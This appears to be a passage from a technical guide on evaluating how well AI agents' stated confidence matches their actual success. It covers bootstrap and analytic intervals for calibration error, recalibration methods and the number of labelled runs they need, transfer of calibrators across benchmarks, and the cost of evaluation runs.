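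Refitting doubled the width of the interval for the recalibrated score and more than doubled it for the step-number baseline. It hardly changed the intervals for the two scores that involve no fitting. Without refitting, the upper end of the interval for the recalibrated score's ECE would have been 0.076, although the data are compatible with 0.133.

The choice of resampling unit mattered less here. The interval was ±0.032 when Lin and colleagues resampled whole runs and ±0.027 when they resampled single reports, a design effect of about 1.4. One reason is that the runs were short, averaging 3.2 reports. Another is that the effects of a lucky success partly cancel in the ECE, because it narrows the gap in bins where the agent is overconfident and widens it in bins where the agent is underconfident. For estimating the success rate, the 954 reports would be equivalent to only about 277 independent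 ones. That is fewer than the 300 runs because long runs supply more reports and therefore get more weight.

Refitting also changed the comparison between the agent's stated probability and the step-number baseline. Without refitting, the baseline appeared better calibrated, and the two ranked runs about equally well. With refitting, the calibration difference was no longer significant (0.068, interval −0.001 to 0.127), and the AUROC difference was 0.045 in favour of the stated probability (interval 0.002 to 0.112).

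The AUROC result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the nested bootstrap puts the fitted baseline at a disadvantage, because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct runs and the baseline is fitted to less data. On the full data, the AUROCs are 0.591 and 0.562, a difference of only 0.029. Second, Lin and colleagues made twelve such comparisons. If no difference were real and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant 46% of the time. They therefore used Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Five of the twelve differences were significant before the correction and two after it, neither of which involved the stated probability. They present the HotpotQA comparison between stated confidence and step number as descriptive only.

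Their second experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs averaging 33.5 steps, which produced about 17,000 reports. But the runs covered only 134 different games, each played about four times, so the researchers resampled games to compute error bars. If repeats of a game were as alike as those in the *ClawsBench* pilot, the 512 runs would give about as much information as 220 independent ones.

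Even so, the stated probability had a higher ECE than the step number (0.209 against 0.021), a lower AUROC (0.533 against 0.755) and a worse Brier score. All three differences remained significant after Holm's correction. The step number is informative in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit.

In a repeat of the experiment on the same 134 games with an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, the step number outperformed the agent's stated confidence by larger margins. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, so the agent tended to state higher probabilities in runs that failed. (This result covers 416 runs. The researchers discarded 96 others because the software that plans the games took too long.) On HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated probability ranked runs significantly better than the step number but was far worse calibrated. So whether stated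 confidence adds anything to the step number depends on the task and the model.

### Late steps that few runs reach

A single ECE over all 954 reports also doesn't show how calibration changes during the run. For each step, the next table gives the stated probability and the success rate among the HotpotQA runs that reached it.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
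| Runs that reached the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Success rate | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.345 | 0.276 | 0.133 |
| Mean stated probability | 0.490 | 0.634 | 0.842 | 0.624 | 0.559 | 0.453 |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Signed gap after recalibration | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

The agent starts out underconfident and ends up overconfident. Recalibration lowers the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but hardly helps at steps 4 to 6, since most of the reports used to fit it come from the first three steps.

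Computing an ECE for each step and reporting the worst is an unreliable way to find such problems. For the stated probability, the worst step had an ECE of 0.289, 2.3 times the pooled figure, but a perfectly calibrated score would often show a similar ratio. Binning bias is largest in the smallest groups, and taking the maximum favors groups whose ECE is inflated by chance.

Lin and colleagues measured this by simulating a score that was calibrated at every step, with the same number of runs at each step and the same bins. Over 20,000 simulations, the median ratio of worst-step to pooled ECE was 2.20, and 95% of the ratios were between 1.13 and 5.02. The observed ratio of 2.3 is well within this range. Of the five scores, only the recalibrated one had a ratio above the range, at 9.3, consistent with the large gaps that recalibration left at the late steps.

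The signed gap shows the problem with far fewer runs. At step 6, the success rate of 0.133 over 15 runs has a standard error of 0.09, so a gap of 0.32 is more than three standard errors from zero. The researchers excluded steps with fewer than 30 reports from the worst-step ECE, which removed the two steps with the largest gaps. They recommend reporting small groups with their sizes instead of dropping them.

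The change also appeared in their other experiments. In this table, "early" means the first two steps on HotpotQA and the first ten on ALFWorld. "Late" means steps 4 to 6 on HotpotQA and steps 41 to 50 on ALFWorld.

| Task and model | Early signed gap (95% interval) | Late signed gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.04) | +0.29 (0.14 to 0.42) |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 (0.19 to 0.30) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.84) |
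| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 (−0.18 to −0.05) | +0.42 (0.36 to 0.48) |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) | +0.83 (0.79 to 0.87) |

All four agents were more overconfident late than early. Gemini's late figure has a wide interval because it rests on only 13 reports. The evaluator should group reports by step number rather than by the fraction of the run completed, because that fraction is unknown while the agent is working. On HotpotQA, grouping by fraction reversed the sign of the early gap, because the first quarter then contained only the opening reports of unusually long runs, most of which failed.

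### Why the ordinary bootstrap misleads for ECE

Resampling whole runs accounts for clustering but doesn't remove the bias of the ECE, because it adds new chance gaps between confidence and success rate to those already in the observed runs. For a perfectly calibrated agent with 100 runs and ten bins, the ECE averages 0.12, but resamples of those runs average about 0.16, and a typical 95% bootstrap interval goes from about 0.09 to 0.23, which excludes the true value of zero. The interval would exclude zero for practically any agent, because an ECE can't be negative and almost no resample has an ECE of exactly zero.

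The intervals from Lin and colleagues show the same shift. The ECE of the recalibrated score was 0.028, but its interval runs from 0.017 to 0.133, much further above the estimate than below it. They state that none of their intervals correct for this bias. The bias is smaller in large samples. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 bootstrap resamples to put 90% intervals on their calibration errors, but they had 25,000 test photographs. With 15 bins, resampling that many photographs adds less than 0.01 to the calibration error.

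One remedy is to correct the bias inside each resample. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) presents four corrections, developed for medical prediction models, that start from gaps measured with a smooth curve. Two of them estimate the bias from the observed gaps and subtract it, much like the simulated correction by Kumar and colleagues. The other two solve for true gaps that would produce the observed ones once chance is added. One of these, global inversion, assumes that the true gaps are all the same fraction of the observed ones and solves for that fraction. If the observed average is no larger than chance alone would produce, the estimate is zero. For the airline's calibrated agent with 100 runs, the average produced by chance alone would be about 0.12 in the binned version.

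In simulations by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, global inversion removed the most bias, though it could slightly increase the average error when there was little bias to remove. An evaluator can apply the correction in every resample, but the researchers say that how often the resulting intervals contain the true value still needs study.

### An interval for the squared calibration error

In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) give an interval for the squared calibration error without resampling. The square root of that error is never smaller than the ordinary ECE, so an upper limit for the root is also an upper limit for the ECE.

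Their estimator multiplies each run's error (label minus confidence) by the error of every other run in its bin and averages the products. Chance errors of different runs are independent, so the products average out to the squared true gap. Leaving out each run's product with itself removes the bias, much as the correction by Kumar and colleagues does. For the ten airline runs, the estimate is 0.004. Its square root is 0.065, compared with an ordinary ECE of 0.195.

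Bootstrapping this estimator brings the bias back. A resample contains copies of the same run, and the product of a run's error with its own copy is always positive. The resampled estimates therefore average about the same as the uncorrected estimate.

The interval has to allow for a second difficulty. If an agent is miscalibrated, the chance error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of runs n grows. If it is calibrated, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a formula for one case is wrong for the other. The procedure deals with both:

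1. Compute the estimate, T, and replace it with zero if it is negative.
2. Calculate its standard error from how much the squared gaps differ between bins and how much the outcomes vary within them.
3. Form the usual interval around T, adjusting the lower limit so that it is never negative.
4. Add zero to the interval if T is less than zσ₀/(n√w).
5. Take square roots.

In step 4, w is the bin width, and z is 1.645 for a 95% interval. The constant σ₀ depends only on the range of possible scores and is 0.258 for scores between 0 and 1. With bins 0.1 wide, the interval excludes zero only if the square root of T is above about 0.16 for 50 runs, 0.12 for 100, 0.07 for 300 and 0.04 for 1,000. These figures happen to match the calibrated agent's average ECE in the earlier table, but T lacks ECE's upward bias, so for a calibrated agent it is usually well below them.

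Sun and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows, under three main conditions:

- The runs are independent of each other and of the data used to build the score.
- The true gap changes smoothly with confidence.
- The scores cover the whole range, and the number of bins grows with the number of runs, but slowly enough that every bin keeps filling up.

To test small samples, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 cases for each of many true calibration errors. Their 90% intervals were valid even with 100 cases. The bootstrap's coverage fell well below 90% when the true error was small. Two other general methods, subsampling and HulC, reached 90% coverage but gave much wider intervals. The results were similar with 1,000 cases per dataset.

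In tests with different numbers of bins, the interval's coverage fell short in one case, with ten bins and scores crowded near 1. An agent that states 0.95 on most of its runs would produce similar scores, so its evaluator should try several bin widths before relying on the interval.

The method used to compute an interval can change the conclusion. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the square root of the estimate was 4.5%. The bootstrap gave an interval from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration. Sun and colleagues' method gave 0 to 8.3%, which includes zero and so isn't evidence of miscalibration, though errors of up to 8.3% remain possible.

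They also tested four language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics, using the models' stated confidence. With 20 bins, the ordinary ECEs were 37%, 14%, 9% and 7%, and only the model with 37% was significantly miscalibrated. The 14% is unsurprising because a calibrated score with a 70% success rate would have an average ECE of about 16% on 100 answers spread evenly over 20 bins.

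Independence is the condition that agent data most often fails to meet. An evaluator should use one confidence score per run and, if the agent repeated its tasks, one randomly chosen run per task. The airline that ran each of its 60 tasks five times would then compute the interval from 60 runs instead of 300.

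## How many labelled runs does it take to fit a recalibration?

A recalibration that adjusts one or two numbers can correct a large error with a few dozen labelled runs. If the airline's agent is overconfident by 0.10, subtracting the measured gap from every score helps on average once the airline has more than about 21 runs. The most flexible of the usual methods needs more than 100. Adjusting a single score doesn't make it better at picking out failures, however many labels the airline collects. Improving that requires more information about each run and a larger model.

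### What each map has to learn

The usual recalibration functions, or maps, differ in how many numbers the labels have to determine:

- A constant shift subtracts the signed gap from every score.
- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score, log(c/(1 − c)), by one number T. With T = 3.5, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.70.
- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.
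- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as confidence rises. The data determine how many steps it has.

Fitting k parameters to n independent runs adds a mean squared error of about k × p(1 − p)/n from chance, where p is the success rate. For the shift, k = 1, and this is the variance of the estimated gap. Isotonic regression has no fixed k, but if the score is unrelated to success, it adds as much error as fitting 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n parameters, which is 3.8 for 25 runs and 5.2 for 100. An informative score produces more steps and more error.

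The table gives the typical (root mean square) error at a 70% success rate. Its last column shows how many runs a map needs before its fitting error is smaller than the error from leaving a miscalibration of 0.10 uncorrected. The last row is for a logistic regression on 48 features of a run, a kind of model described later in this section.

| Map | Numbers fitted | 25 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs | Runs needed to improve on an error of 0.10 |
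|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift or temperature | 1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 21 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 42 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.8 to 7.5 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 110 |
| 48 features, no safeguards | 49 | – | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1,030 |

Among the maps that adjust one score, isotonic regression therefore overfits first. Smaller errors also take more runs to correct. If the agent is overconfident by only 0.05, even the shift needs about 84 runs. With fewer, the airline does better on average by leaving the scores alone.

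A simple map may be unable to make the needed correction. Temperature scaling moves scores towards 0.5 or away from it, but never across it. If an agent states 0.95 and succeeds 40% of the time, the best temperature leaves its confidence at 0.5. Platt scaling can bring it down to 0.4, which makes it a sensible default for 50 to 100 runs.

### Why labels don't improve the ranking

A shift, a temperature or a Platt curve with a positive slope keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a Platt slope fitted on few runs can be negative, which reverses the ranking. For a score with a true AUROC of 0.6 and an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, this happens in roughly a fifth of fits on 25 runs and 6% of fits on 100.

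Isotonic regression keeps the order of the scores but creates ties. It starts with the success rate at each score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher score has the lower rate. In the ten airline runs from the first section, both runs at 0.80 failed, both at 0.85 succeeded, the one at 0.90 failed and all five at 0.95 succeeded. The method merges 0.85 with 0.90 and maps both to 0.67, because two of those three runs succeeded. It maps 0.80 to 0 and 0.95 to 1.

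On these ten runs the result looks excellent. The ECE is zero, and the Brier score falls from 0.215 to 0.067. The AUROC rises from 0.905 to 0.952 because the failure at 0.90 now ties with two successes that it used to outrank. On new runs, the tie lowers the AUROC if runs at 0.90 really do succeed more often than runs at 0.85. A success and a failure with those two scores now count as a half-correct pair, whereas the raw scores would have put most such pairs in the right order. The airline can avoid this loss by ranking runs with the raw score and using the corrected one only as a probability.

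On the full data from Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs, recalibration hardly changed the stated probability's AUROC, lowering it only from 0.591 to 0.588. In bootstrap resamples, which contain fewer distinct runs, it reduced the stated probability's AUROC lead over the step-number baseline from 0.045 to 0.016. Lin and colleagues attribute this drop to coarser steps in the recalibration function, which create ties.

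Their ALFWorld agent built on Llama-3.1-8B tended to state higher probabilities when it failed than when it succeeded (AUROC 0.293). A non-decreasing step function cannot reverse that order, so the fit was almost constant. The recalibrated score had an ECE below 0.001, but its AUROC was 0.498, and its Brier score of 0.098 was the same as that of a constant forecast of 11%, the success rate across all reports. Ranking by ECE alone would have put it first in the comparison.

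### What 25 labelled runs bought in one study

Lin and colleagues also measured how the benefit of fitting grows with the number of labels. They split their 300 HotpotQA runs 400 times, each time fitting on one part and evaluating on the rest. They fitted two scores, the stated probability with isotonic regression and the baseline that predicts success from the step number. Each had a lower ECE than the raw stated probability in about three quarters of the comparisons with 25 labelled runs, and in almost all of them with 200.

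So few labels were enough because the raw score's ECE of 0.125 was easy to beat. By a rough calculation, a constant forecast equal to the success rate in 25 runs misses the true rate by more than 0.125 in about 19% of samples, and with 200 runs it almost never does. An agent with an ECE of 0.05 would need many more labels for the same result.

The labels did not improve the ranking. The step-number baseline had an AUROC of about 0.56 at every fitting size, and the recalibrated score only recovered the raw score's ranking quality. The best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.630, came from multiplying the agent's confidences in its individual steps, which needs no labels. These figures come from one model on short runs, and all the splits reuse the same 300 questions.

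Mathematical guarantees require far more data. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) analyses an agent that updates its estimate of success after each step and hands over to a stronger agent or a person when the estimate is too low. The agent must learn how often each kind of signal occurs in successful and in failed runs. If it sorts signals into ten bins, the rarest bin has a probability of at most 0.1, so the theorem requires at least about 1,340 labelled signals for each outcome at 95% confidence. Even then, the bound on the estimate's error is 0.5 per step, which makes it useless after two steps. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't predict how many runs a real agent needs.

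### Cross-fitting spares runs

An evaluator with 100 labelled runs could fit a map on 50 and evaluate it on the other 50. Cross-fitting, which applies the cross-validation described in the first section to maps, makes better use of the runs. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide that isn't about agents, recommends cross-fitting with five parts. Each map is then fit on 80 runs and the evaluation uses all 100, so the standard error of the signed gap is about 30% smaller than with 50 evaluation runs. The airline can then fit the final map on all 100 runs, and that map should do slightly better than the evaluation suggests.

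*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* compares the two approaches on a related problem, correcting an ECE for errors in the labels. Five-fold cross-fitting had a lower average error than splitting the data in half in all three simulated conditions. Using every example for both fitting and evaluation did about as well as cross-fitting, probably because the correction has few fitted numbers. An isotonic staircase always looks perfectly calibrated on the runs used to fit it, so the airline can't reuse its runs this way with a flexible map.

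Cross-fitting puts runs from the same source on both sides of every split, so it can't test whether the map will hold for a new kind of request. The guide therefore also holds out a whole set of items.

### A model that reads the whole run

To improve the ranking, a model needs information that the original score lacks. Zhang, Xiong and Wu built one for agents, called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It uses the probabilities that the language model gave to the words it wrote at each step, and summarises them in 48 features:

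- 19 describe how these probabilities change from step to step, for example whether they rise between the first step and the last.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are over the run.
- 5 count steps and words.

A logistic regression turns the features into one confidence score. Without constraints, its 49 weights (one for each of the 48 features, plus a constant) would fit noise in any sample of a few hundred runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu therefore add a penalty on large weights, which keeps a weight near zero unless the data clearly support a larger value. One version keeps all the features. The other, HTC-Reduced, sets many weights to exactly zero, which left between 5 and 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

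The HTC experiments covered eight benchmarks, with up to 500 runs on each. The table compares HTC-Reduced with a simpler score, the average word probability in the last step. SimpleQA contains factual questions, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains questions that are hard even for experts.

| Score | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC | GPQA: ECE, AUROC | HLE: ECE, AUROC |
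|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step probability | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| Same, temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| HTC-Reduced | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

Fitting one number reduced the ECE on SimpleQA almost as much as HTC did. HTC's advantage there is in ranking. The largest gap in the table, 0.436 against 0.031 on HLE, reflects a limit of temperature scaling more than a strength of HTC. The reported ECE and Brier scores imply that the agent answered only about 10% of these questions correctly. Temperature scaling can't lower a confidence of 0.79 below 0.5, so an error of at least 0.40 remains. Platt scaling could have removed this error. HTC's Brier score on HLE, 0.090, is what a constant forecast of 10% would get.

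Zhang, Xiong and Wu's learning curves on SimpleQA compare HTC with five more flexible models at 100 to 400 runs: two neural networks that read the raw sequence of probabilities, and a third network, a Gaussian process and a set of decision trees that use the 48 features. HTC had a lower average error at every size and varied much less. This is expected from the fitting error, because the networks have thousands of weights and at most 400 labels. (The layer sizes given for one of them imply about 21,000 weights, not the 4,000 to 6,000 that the paper states.) But the curves don't include a one- or two-number map, the alternative an evaluator with 100 runs would consider.

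Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) made that comparison in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* They reran HTC with three small coding models on three sets of tasks and compared it with a two-number map fitted to a single overall word probability. The smallest set had 200 Bash tasks. For these, the last column of the table gives the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated score would get with ten equal-mass bins.

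| Model (success rate) | Two-number map: AUROC, ECE | HTC: AUROC, ECE | ECE of a calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B (33.5%) | 0.627, 0.112 | 0.743, 0.095 | 0.084 |
| Qwen 7B (30.3%) | 0.510, 0.052 | 0.575, 0.107 | 0.082 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B (22.5%) | 0.482, 0.006 | 0.698, 0.075 | 0.075 |

With 200 labelled runs, HTC's extra features improved the ranking, giving it the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task set. It also had the lower Brier score in eight. Its ECE was worse in five, but this doesn't show that HTC is badly calibrated, since on the Bash tasks its ECE is close to what chance alone would produce. The two-number map got an ECE of 0.006 for DeepSeek because its score was nearly constant, so almost all runs shared a bin and binning bias was small.

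Mammen and colleagues also tested their own probe, which predicts success from the model's internal activations, compressed to 64 numbers. It ranked runs best in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was DeepSeek on Bash, where its AUROC was 0.650. That combination had only about 45 successful runs, the fewest of all, which is little data for fitting a model with 64 inputs.

### Can a calibrator move to a new benchmark?

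The airline could do without labels of its own if a calibrator worked on tasks it was never fitted to. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained HTC on one benchmark and applied it to others. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.082 for one trained on HotpotQA itself. With 500 runs, a difference of 0.012 is within the noise, so it doesn't establish their claim that the transferred calibrator outperformed direct training.

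Other transfers failed badly. A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, had an ECE of 0.504 on HLE, against 0.031 for direct training. Its ranking carried over completely, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644, but its predicted success rate was much too high. Labelling 25 HLE runs would be enough to remove most of the 0.50 error by fitting a shift, because the success rate estimated from them has a standard error of only 0.06.

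*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports a similar finding by Li and Yang, who recovered most of the calibration on a new data source by fitting a temperature or a Platt curve to as few as 50 labelled examples. This works because a model's ranking transfers better than the level of its confidence. The ranking does not always transfer, though. HTC's AUROC on GPQA was 0.629 when it was trained on SimpleQA, compared with 0.706 when it was trained directly on GPQA.

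For their main transfer result, Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained a general calibrator on about 3,450 runs pooled from their other seven benchmarks and applied it unchanged to GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve planning, web searches and documents. They compared it with HTC-Reduced trained on GAIA. The general calibrator did have the lowest ECE, as stated in the abstract, but HTC-Reduced did better on the other two measures.

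GAIA's validation set has only 165 tasks, so the last column estimates how much each difference would vary by chance.

| Measure | General calibrator | Trained on GAIA | Difference | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.024 | 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.245 | 0.233 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

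None of the three differences reaches two standard errors. The standard errors assume a success rate of 35% to 40%, which the paper's other GAIA figures imply. The standard error for the Brier score also assumes that the two calibrators typically differ by 0.1 on a run, and the one for the AUROC assumes that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The paper gives spreads of 0.006 and 0.010 for the two ECEs, but these come from repeating the fit with different random seeds on the same 165 runs, so they leave out the variation due to which tasks GAIA happens to contain.

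The sample is therefore too small to show which calibrator is better. Detecting an AUROC difference of 0.039 with 80% probability would take about 1,600 runs, ten times as many as GAIA has. Both ECEs are also only slightly above 0.095, the average for a perfectly calibrated score with 165 runs and ten equal-mass bins. Always forecasting the success rate would give a Brier score of 0.23 or 0.24, as good as either calibrator's. The experiment supports the more modest claim that a calibrator that had never seen GAIA did about as well as one trained on roughly 130 GAIA runs at a time.

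### Sharing labels between request types

The airline's agent might also be well calibrated on seat changes but overconfident on refunds, and one map for all requests would not correct for that difference. A separate map for each request type would, but each map would be fitted on fewer labels. In the guide to typed decisions, only groups with enough items get their own map, and the scores of smaller groups stay unchanged.

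A compromise between one map and many uses the labels better. Suppose the airline has 100 runs, 20 for each of five request types, and the agent's true signed gap varies between types with a standard deviation of 0.10. A shift fitted on 20 runs has a variance of 0.21/20, or 0.0105, while the true variance between types is 0.01. The best estimate for each type therefore lies almost halfway between its own gap and the average gap of all types:

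weight on the type's own gap = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0105) = 0.49

The typical error is about 0.10 with a single shift for all types, 0.10 with separate shifts, and 0.08 with the compromise. Separate shifts would need 34 runs per type to match the compromise, or about 170 runs in total instead of 100. Type-specific shifts can also improve the ranking across all requests, because they can reorder a refund relative to a seat change while keeping the order within each type.

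The weight depends on how much the types really differ, and five groups of 20 runs give only a rough estimate of that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this spread as a quantity to estimate. In its model, the agent has a separate success probability for each task, and the average pass rate doesn't show how much these probabilities vary. If the airline assumes too little variation, it pulls every type too far towards the average and hides real problems with refunds, while if it assumes too much, it fits the noise in each type's 20 runs.

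*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) replaces the fixed types with a bank of the agent's past runs and their outcomes. It sets the confidence for each task using the most similar runs in the bank, so it can improve the ranking as well as the level. With labels from a separate judge model, the method reached an AUROC of 0.871 and an ECE of 0.082. This was as good as running the agent ten times and checking whether the answers agree, at a fifth of the cost.

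However, the labels have to come from outside the agent. Treating the agent's own majority answer as the truth filled the bank with confident failures labelled as successes. On questions where the majority was wrong, this raised the agent's confidence by 0.13 to 0.25 compared with a bank of true outcomes.

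## What do the runs cost, and should a budget buy more tasks or more repeats?

Labels come from completed runs, and a single run costs between 8 cents and nearly two dollars in recent price data. The 535 runs that bring the bias of a ten-bin ECE below 0.05 therefore cost between $43 and $1,000, not counting the cost of having people check the labels. The airline can spend its budget on new tasks or on repeats of the tasks it already has. New tasks give more information per run, so repeats are worth buying mainly when new tasks are expensive or unavailable.

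### What one run costs

The largest cost is usually tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, which providers charge for. A typical agent sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, so the bill grows faster than the number of steps. If each of 30 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the last step reads about 30,000 tokens but the whole run reads 465,000. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by automated tests. The runs averaged about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls each.

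*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues, 2026) reports what it cost to run two agents once on every task in a benchmark. An agent using GPT 5.2 Codex cost $225 for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 45 cents per run. One using DeepSeek V3.2 cost $114 for the 296 tasks of a multilingual version, or 39 cents per run.

The software around the model can change the price far more than that. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave the same programming job to two coding agents that used the same model from the same provider. At list prices, a run cost $0.08 with the agent pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Most of the gap arose because one agent's requests made much better use of the prompt cache, which lets a provider charge less for text it has already processed. The runs used flat-rate subscriptions, so these costs are projections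 from token counts.

Running the tools and the environment adds to the cost of tokens. Each run in that study could use up to five hours of processor time. At an assumed 5 cents per hour, five hours would cost 25 cents, three times what the cheaper agent spent on tokens. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific tasks, each agent occupied a graphics processor for up to 20 minutes, which would cost up to 67 cents at an assumed $2 per hour.

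Labelling can be the smallest cost or the largest, depending on how runs are judged. A test suite or a database comparison costs almost nothing per run. A person who takes ten minutes to judge a run, at an assumed $60 an hour, adds $10, which is more than five times the cost of the most expensive run above.

The next table shows what the sample sizes from earlier sections cost at these prices, for an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks. The last column adds the $10 label to the price of the expensive run.

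| What the airline wants | Runs | $0.08 per run | $1.86 per run | $11.86 per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold that, with 95% confidence, lets through at most 10% of failures | 97 | $8 | $180 | $1,150 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point signed gap, or an AUROC of 0.7 to within ±0.10 | 140 | $11 | $260 | $1,660 |
| ECE bias below 0.05 with ten bins | 535 | $43 | $1,000 | $6,350 |
| An AUROC of 0.7 to within ±0.05 | 550 | $44 | $1,020 | $6,520 |
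| An 80% chance of telling AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 apart on the same runs, if their errors are uncorrelated | 2,130 | $170 | $3,960 | $25,300 |
| ECE bias below 0.02 with ten bins | 3,340 | $270 | $6,200 | $39,600 |

A study that fits a Platt curve on 100 runs, sets the threshold on another 97 and measures the AUROC on another 140 needs 337 runs in total. These cost $27, $630 or $4,000, depending on the price per run. If the agent succeeds on 95% of its tasks, setting the threshold and measuring the AUROC each take five to six times as many runs, because failures are rare.

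Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones. In the simulated shop from the second section, runs that hit the step limit were three times as long as completed runs. Without a cache, a run three times as long reads about nine times as many tokens, so an evaluator who budgets from a few quick successes will run out of money early.

At 8 cents per run, even the largest sample in the table costs less than $300. The limit is then the number of different tasks. τ²-bench has only 50 airline tasks and GAIA's validation set has 165, so an evaluator who has run them all can only spend leftover money on repeats.

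### Chance within a task and differences between tasks

Suppose the airline runs M tasks N times each. The agent has its own success probability on each task, perhaps 95% for a seat change and 40% for a group refund. Let B be the variance of these probabilities between tasks. Let W be the average variance within a task, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. The variance of the overall success rate is then

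variance = B/M + W/(M × N)

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* contains the derivation. More repeats shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. In the paper's simulated example, an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The estimated standard error of its success rate is 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. Even with unlimited repeats of 20 such tasks, the standard error would be about 6.5 points.

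Because each label is 0 or 1, B and W always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate. B's share of that total is the intraclass correlation from the section on clusters, which was 0.48 in the *ClawsBench* pilot. The hierarchical framework paper also reports results for a Qwen model on about 100 tasks in each of five business domains, with means and standard errors from which the share can be calculated. Assuming 20 runs per task, it is 34% for banking support, 38% for car insurance, 43% for bookings, 47% for consulting and 70% for retail. This model tends to either succeed or fail consistently on a given retail task, whereas the outcome of a banking task depends more on chance.

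Wiedmann and colleagues measured a similar split between repeats and configurations. They varied a coding agent's instructions, time limit, model and other settings to get 432 configurations, and ran each one five times on each of four scientific tasks. Among runs that made a serious attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. Agreement between repeats depended heavily on the task. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, it was 0.99 for classifying DNA sequences and 0.73 for estimating the distance of galaxies. A ratio measured on one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

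The airline can estimate W from a small pilot that runs each task twice. Two runs of a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree estimates W. If they disagree on 11 of 50 tasks, W is about 0.11. With a 70% success rate, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so B is about 0.21 − 0.11 = 0.10.

### The best number of repeats

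The choice also depends on what a new task costs. Someone has to write the request, prepare the database and work out the correct final state. Let T be that cost per task and R the cost of each run, including its label. A budget then buys M = budget/(T + N × R) tasks. Substituting this into the variance gives

variance = (B + W/N) × (T + N × R) / budget

The product in the numerator multiplies out to BT + WR + N × BR + WT/N. Only the last two terms depend on N. One grows with N and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

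best N = √((T × W) / (R × B))

If the result is below 1, the airline should run each task once. This is always the case when tasks are free, because T is then zero. The table shows the standard error for a $5,000 budget when a run costs $1.86, the success rate is 70% and B makes up 48% of the variance.

| Runs per task | Tasks free | Tasks cost $10 each | Tasks cost $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points | 6.5 points |
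| 2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

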